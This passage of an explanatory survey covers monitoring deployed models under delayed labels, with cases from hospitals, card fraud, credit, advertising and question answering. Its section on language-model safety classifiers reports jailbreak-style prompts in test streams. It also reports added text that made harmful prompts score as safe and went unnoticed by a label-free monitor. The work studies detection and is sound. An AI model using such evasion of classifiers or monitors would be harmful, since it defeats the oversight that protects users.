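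Other studies vary the delay only for labelled methods. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), a label delay of 10,000 cases delayed detections by about 10,000 cases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a policy for choosing between retraining a model, alerting a person and returning to an earlier version. On one group of data streams, cutting the label delay from 800 cases to 200 or to zero improved the policy's overall score. On a group of insect data streams, cutting it to zero made the score much worse. Faster labels bring earlier alarms, but the benefit also depends on whether the operator's response suits the change.

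### Speed and validity

For the intensive care transfers, the drift test raises an alarm 17 days before the labelled sequential test, and 14 of those days are due to label delay. Lowering the accepted chance of ever having a false alarm from 5% to 0.5% adds just over one day. In a test against a fixed limit of 13%, the hospital needs about 157 patients to detect a jump to 20% if it accepts a 5% chance, and about 278 if it accepts only 0.5%.

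A stricter guarantee adds much more time when the risk is only slightly above the limit. For the drug, the same change would lengthen evidence gathering from about 70 days to about 120. The hospital could shorten it by choosing a lower tolerance, but then shifts it now considers harmless would count as harmful.

Prati and de Faria point out that an estimate from the available labels is correct for the past but out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome. To get an estimate for today's patients sooner, the hospital has to assume something about their missing outcomes, such as that early deaths predict later ones or that the model's confidence is still accurate. Under concept shift, estimates based on confidence typically overstate a model's performance, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

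A drift test gives a valid result on 1 June without these assumptions, but the staff still have to find out whether the change matters.

### Label-free alarms as prompts for investigation

An alarm can be useful even if it doesn't prove harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log the monitor's alerts and have data staff or a governance committee review them periodically. The reviewers could then order a closer audit, run another model silently alongside the first, or retrain the first.

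This approach is useful in the transfer example because staff could act without an estimate of the error rate. On 1 June, they could see which inputs had changed and learn that half the new patients came from intensive care. They could ask the senior doctor to review every transfer instead of relying on the model's flags, and arrange to record those patients' outcomes on day 14.

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) uses a similar idea in a two-stage test for settings where labels are expensive. After detecting a possible change, the test requests labels and uses them to confirm or reject it. The paper includes this second stage because detectors that don't use labels are prone to false positives.

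The objection is alert fatigue: Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable their monitors after frequent alarms. Suppose the hospital has four benign shifts in a year and one harmful shift that is visible in the inputs, and the weekly drift test detects each of them once. With the 2.6 alarms expected by chance, the hospital would average 7.6 alarms a year, only one of them for a harmful shift.

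Better statistics can remove only some of these alarms. A stricter cut-off would eliminate most of the chance alarms, but the nursing home raises the share of older patients by 30 percentage points and would trigger an alarm at almost any cut-off. Larger batches make results less noisy, but they delay the alarm and make small harmless changes easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues leave the batch size to the user, partly because users differ in how many alerts they can tolerate.

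Whether eight alarms are too many depends on how the hospital responds to them. If staff spend an hour checking which inputs changed, the hospital can easily handle eight a year. If they retrain the model or switch it off after every alarm, most of that effort will be wasted, and doctors will lose the model's correct warnings while it is off. Label-free alarms therefore suit responses that take little work and are easy to reverse. Retraining or withdrawing the model because it has got worse usually requires evidence from outcomes.

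The hospital should expect the drift test to raise no alarm after the new drug arrives, but staff may mistake this for a sign that the model is working. A 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), confirmed that detectors without labels miss this kind of change.

The hospital should therefore run the labelled test all the time, not only after a drift alarm. Otherwise, only a chance drift alarm would start the test after the drug arrives. Repeated starts would also weaken the false alarm limit. If six or seven harmless drift alarms a year each started a new labelled test at 5%, the chance that at least one of those tests gives a false alarm could be as high as a third.

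## Which deployed systems get labels soon enough?

A test that uses outcome labels is most useful when the labels arrive while staff can still act on them. This depends on how long the delay is relative to how fast conditions change, what share of the labels ever arrives, and whether the model's decisions affect the labels. Flight-delay prediction does well on these criteria, consumer credit does badly, and hospitals and card fraud fall in between. For language models, the delay depends mainly on how soon somebody checks the answers.

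*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of data streams with late labels, divides the label delay by the length of the drift and tests ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. If the drift is steady, a ratio below 1 is also the fraction of the drift that is complete when the first affected labels arrive. With the hospital's 14-day delay, an eight-week drift has a ratio of 0.25, so it is a quarter complete when those labels arrive. A one-week drift has a ratio of 2 and ends a week before they arrive.

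The ratio is less helpful for a sudden change like the new drug, because the change takes almost no time. In that case, the duration of the new conditions matters instead, as in the ratio that El Halabi and Brandt use.

### Delays by field

| Prediction | Typical delay | Labels that never arrive | Can the decision affect the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delay | Hours | Few | Rarely |
| Death in hospital within two weeks | Two weeks, plus record-keeping | Deaths after discharge | Yes, through treatment |
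| Card fraud | Days to weeks | Fraud that nobody reports | Yes, if the bank blocks the payment |
| Loan default | About 12 months | Refused applicants | Yes |
| Purchase after a click on an advert | None for a quick purchase, but "no purchase" takes the full waiting period | People who never saw the advert | Yes |
| Correct answer to a question | Until somebody checks | Unchecked answers | Usually not |

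**Flights.** Prati and de Faria used a public dataset of airline flights in which labels took 132 minutes on average and 655 at most, a delay short enough for an operator to wait. When they filled in the pending labels from the model's own confidence, its estimated accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, about the same amount by which the model was overconfident.

**Hospitals.** Subasri and colleagues found in Toronto that late records can add to the two-week wait. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cites research in which other clinical labels lag by months or years, so a hospital may be able to monitor one of its models in time but not another.

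**Card fraud.** Banks learn of most fraud days or weeks later, when customers report charges they didn't make. Investigators can check flagged payments sooner, so the earliest labels come mainly from those payments. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, fraudsters deliberately change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments, so a drift detector may miss the change. Banks' own checks on new software add to the delay, and confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

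**Credit.** As du Pisanie and colleagues noted, lenders may wait 12 months to learn who has defaulted. If interest rates rise over six months, the ratio of delay to drift is 2. A random audit of refused applicants would also take a year to give results.

**Advertising.** An advertiser can record a purchase as soon as it happens, but can record that a customer didn't buy only after a chosen waiting period. Early data therefore over-represent quick buyers, as in the study of conversion rates described earlier. If a holiday sale lasts three days and the waiting period is a week, the complete labels arrive after the sale has ended.

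### What longer delays do

In the mental-health simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, the labelled detector never raised an alarm when labels took a month or a year to arrive. The researchers consider a year arguably the most realistic delay for mental-health outcomes.

But the simulated stream lasted only about 33 days. By the end, the detector with a one-month delay had labels only for the first few days, when precision was still within 3 percentage points of its starting value. If the stream had continued, the labels that triggered the first alarm in the test without a delay would have arrived around day 40 with a one-month delay and around day 375 with a one-year delay. The experiment therefore shows how long an operator would remain unaware of the change, not that the detector would never catch it.

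Lafrance and colleagues suggest using the wait to test the model against imagined changes before deployment. In their simulator, the model's precision fell below 70% when the link between work problems and treatment was about 35% weaker (21% to 44% across repeated simulations). Of the five inputs that mattered most to the model, work problems was the only one for which precision fell that low before the link was 50% weaker. An employer could watch the question about work problems closely without waiting a year for outcomes. However, the result depends on a simulator fitted to old data and doesn't cover changes that nobody thought to simulate.

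Prati and de Faria cite a 2026 study by Parreira and Prati that compared seven levels of delay on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay increased.

In simulations, Prati and de Faria found that missing labels can matter far more than late ones. They measured recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags, with a memory of about 100 cases. A delay of about 25 cases changed the average estimate by less than 1 percentage point. Hiding the labels of most flagged cases, as happens when a lender refuses everyone it flags, lowered measured recall by 43 percentage points, with or without the delay.

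A correction for missing labels can still be inaccurate when labels arrive late. In a test on 284,807 real card payments, Prati and de Faria hid the labels of about nine in ten flagged payments and replaced them with the model's recalibrated probabilities. The substitution reduced the error in measured recall from 43 points to 1. When the labels also arrived about 300 payments late, the corrected estimate was 14 points too low.

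A long enough wait for labels makes the evidence inadequate even without drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels for online payments. After 60 days, its evidence score was 0.418 with no drift and 0.242 with concept drift, both below the paper's cut-off of 0.5.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates how likely a prompt to a language model, or the model's reply, is to be harmful. Whether a prompt is harmful is a matter of judgement, and labels usually don't arrive in real time. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that periodic reviews may find a problem only after days or weeks, and tests a monitor that needs no labels.

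The monitor keeps the classifier's scores for the latest 100 or 200 prompts and compares them with scores from an earlier reference period. Its statistic is

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_old(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of prompts that score x or less. For example, if 10% of old prompts and 45% of recent ones score above 0.5, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile.

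The main experiment's 800 configurations combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish, or real attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams. For 106 of them, it raised one either before the shift or on a matching stream without a shift. Leong counts the other 694, or 86.8%, as valid detections. With a window of 100, these detections took about 40 prompts on average.

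False alarm rates on the unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. The prompts in those streams were among those used to set the threshold, so the rates aren't an independent check. With a more varied mix of harmless prompts, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Even 2% would be high for a busy service, because each stream was only 500 prompts long. A million prompts a day would fill 2,000 streams of that length, so a monitor that restarted after each one would average 40 false alarms a day.

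The labels in this experiment come from how Leong built the datasets, with every prompt before the shift counted as harmless and every prompt after it as harmful. An alarm therefore shows that the mix of scores has changed, but not that the classifier has become less accurate. The mix can change because the classifier is correctly giving high scores to harmful prompts.

A smaller test by Leong shows the opposite problem. It used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made one classifier score them as safe. That classifier's own monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. A few human labels for those prompts would have revealed the errors.

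After an alarm, the system also weights old cases to resemble the new prompts, which is meant to restore the coverage of its prediction sets. For one classifier facing paraphrased requests, coverage had fallen from 91% to 39.5%, and the weights raised it to 78.5%, still below the 90% target. For the other three classifiers, the method failed without warning. It separated old prompts from new ones so easily that every old case received the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as not weighting them.

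Compressing the classifiers' internal data to 32 dimensions raised coverage on one kind of shift, from 55.5% to 88.5% for one classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another. This result is experimental and comes with no guarantee, because the calibration set contained only harmless prompts and the new prompts all counted as harmful. That change wasn't a covariate shift, and no weights could have met the theory's conditions.

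### Answers that somebody has to judge

A question-answering service can get labels within minutes if it pays people to check answers. Otherwise it may never get them. Dubey and Huo's retrieval system looks up documents held in several places and returns a set of possible answers from a fixed list. Its monitor needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, but the operator can decide in advance to leave some questions out. In their tests, the false alarm limits held when one in ten questions was labelled.

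Delayed labels are harder to handle when a service updates its model while reviewers are still checking older answers, because the theorem on harmless delays covers only a fixed configuration. Recalibrating after each update also requires labels. For 20 updates, Dubey and Huo reduced the extra labels needed from 21,000 to 1,000 by reusing questions that the service had already labelled. If each label takes five minutes, that saves reviewers about 1,670 hours.

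Operators can detect some changes without outcome labels because they made the changes themselves. When one part of the system changed without a new calibration, the monitor detected 56.6% of the harmful changes. Dubey and Huo then had the system compare each part's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version, and the share of later questions whose error rate exceeded the limit fell from 29.8% to 0.4%.

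How a service chooses which answers to check also affects its estimate of the error rate. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers a day, 80 of them wrong, and half the users who get a wrong answer complain. If complaints are its only source of labels, it has 40 labels, all of them errors. This is a more extreme form of the hospital's problem with early deaths. Checking 100 answers chosen at random would find about eight errors and give an unbiased estimate.

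Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use old labels to decide how far a new model may depart from an old one. The operator needs a model whose risk is already acceptable, together with a record of whether each of its past actions broke a rule. The method limits how much more likely any action can become:

new probability ∝ min(π_new, β × π_safe),

where π_safe and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an action. A larger β allows a greater departure.

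Suppose a medical chatbot can reply in three ways, and β is 2:

| Reply | Share that breaks a rule | Old model | New model | Limited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a doctor | 2% | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Give general advice | 5% | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Recommend a treatment | 20% | 10% | 60% | 33% |
| **Overall risk** | | **4.7%** | **13.4%** | **9.0%** |

Without this constraint, the new model would exceed a 10% risk limit. The method raises β from a small value until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed the risk limit. It estimates this risk by reweighting the old model's labelled actions. It calculates the weights from the two models' known probabilities, so the operator doesn't have to estimate them from new inputs or wait for new labels.

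If a loss can't exceed B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen β would change if one calibration case were different. With a limit of 10%, losses of 0 or 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The exact weights are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations. The guarantee also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of questions and that the same action remains equally risky. If medical advice changes, the old labels may be wrong for the new period.

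The experiments avoided label delay. In one, a language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a protein design problem, and a formula immediately determined which were feasible. A laboratory would have to make and test each protein to get a label. Without risk control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate limits on risk slightly improved the best results, probably because fewer attempts were wasted.

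### When the judge is wrong

Conformal guarantees treat the recorded label as correct. If a person or a model supplies that label, the guarantee limits errors as measured against that person's or model's judgment.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. GPT-4o had split each answer into claims, and the labels came from checking these claims against reference answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below its target on average. But the measured share could be wrong if a reference answer was out of date or GPT-4o left out an important qualification, and neither error would affect the formal result.

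Labels assigned by source can also be wrong. When Leong asked a language model to paraphrase harmful requests, a manual check found that about 14% to 20% of the results were refusals, which still counted as harmful prompts. In another group of 300 prompts, the software cut off long prompts after 1,000 characters, so for 200 of them the classifiers received only the harmless opening of a prompt labeled "harmful".

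To see how such mistakes affect a monitor, suppose a question-answering service has the hospital's error rate of 8% and limit of 13%. Its judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. If the true error rate is p, the judge records an error rate of

0.80 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p).

| True error rate | Correct answers the judge rejects | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 8.2% |
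| 14% | 2% | 12.9% |
| 8% | 8% | 13.8% |

In the second row, the service's true rate is above its limit, but the recorded rate is just below it. In the third, the operator has switched to a stricter judge, and the recorded rate rises above the limit even though the answers are as good as before. More labels from the same judge would make the recorded rate more precise without correcting its error.

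The operator can correct the figure if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. For the second row, (0.129 − 0.02)/0.78 gives the true 14%. The judge's error rates may change when users start asking different questions, so experts have to recheck a random sample of recent answers. Prediction-powered inference can then use the judge's verdicts as predictions and the experts' decisions as labels. The experts also make errors, and a second expert who reviews some of the same answers can reveal only those on which the two disagree.

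### Replays and live services

None of the experiments in this section tested a guarantee on a live service. Leong assembled streams from existing prompts, Prinster and colleagues used benchmarks and artificial tasks, and Dubey and Huo replayed stored model scores. Dubey and Huo list a live test of their system as an open problem. Companies may use such methods without publishing the results, but these studies provide no evidence that they do.

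Documented industry practice is simpler. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes financial firms that rely on the population stability index, wait months for fraud labels, and run new models silently alongside old ones, all without known error rates. Its closest example for card fraud is PRODEM, which uses a second model to predict each month whether the first has deteriorated. PRODEM's developers tested it on private Mastercard data, and according to the paper, PRODEM doesn't include a measure of how reliable its estimates are.

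Replays of old data leave out some of the problems of a live service. The researcher already has every label and can choose when to reveal it. In Dubey and Huo's delay tests, for example, the arrival times were unrelated to the errors, as their theorem requires. In a live service, complaints arrive first, reviewers fall behind, and staff change the system after an alarm. Before relying on any guarantee, an operator could check for the first two problems by running the monitor silently for a few months and recording when each label arrives, who supplied it, and which labels never arrive.
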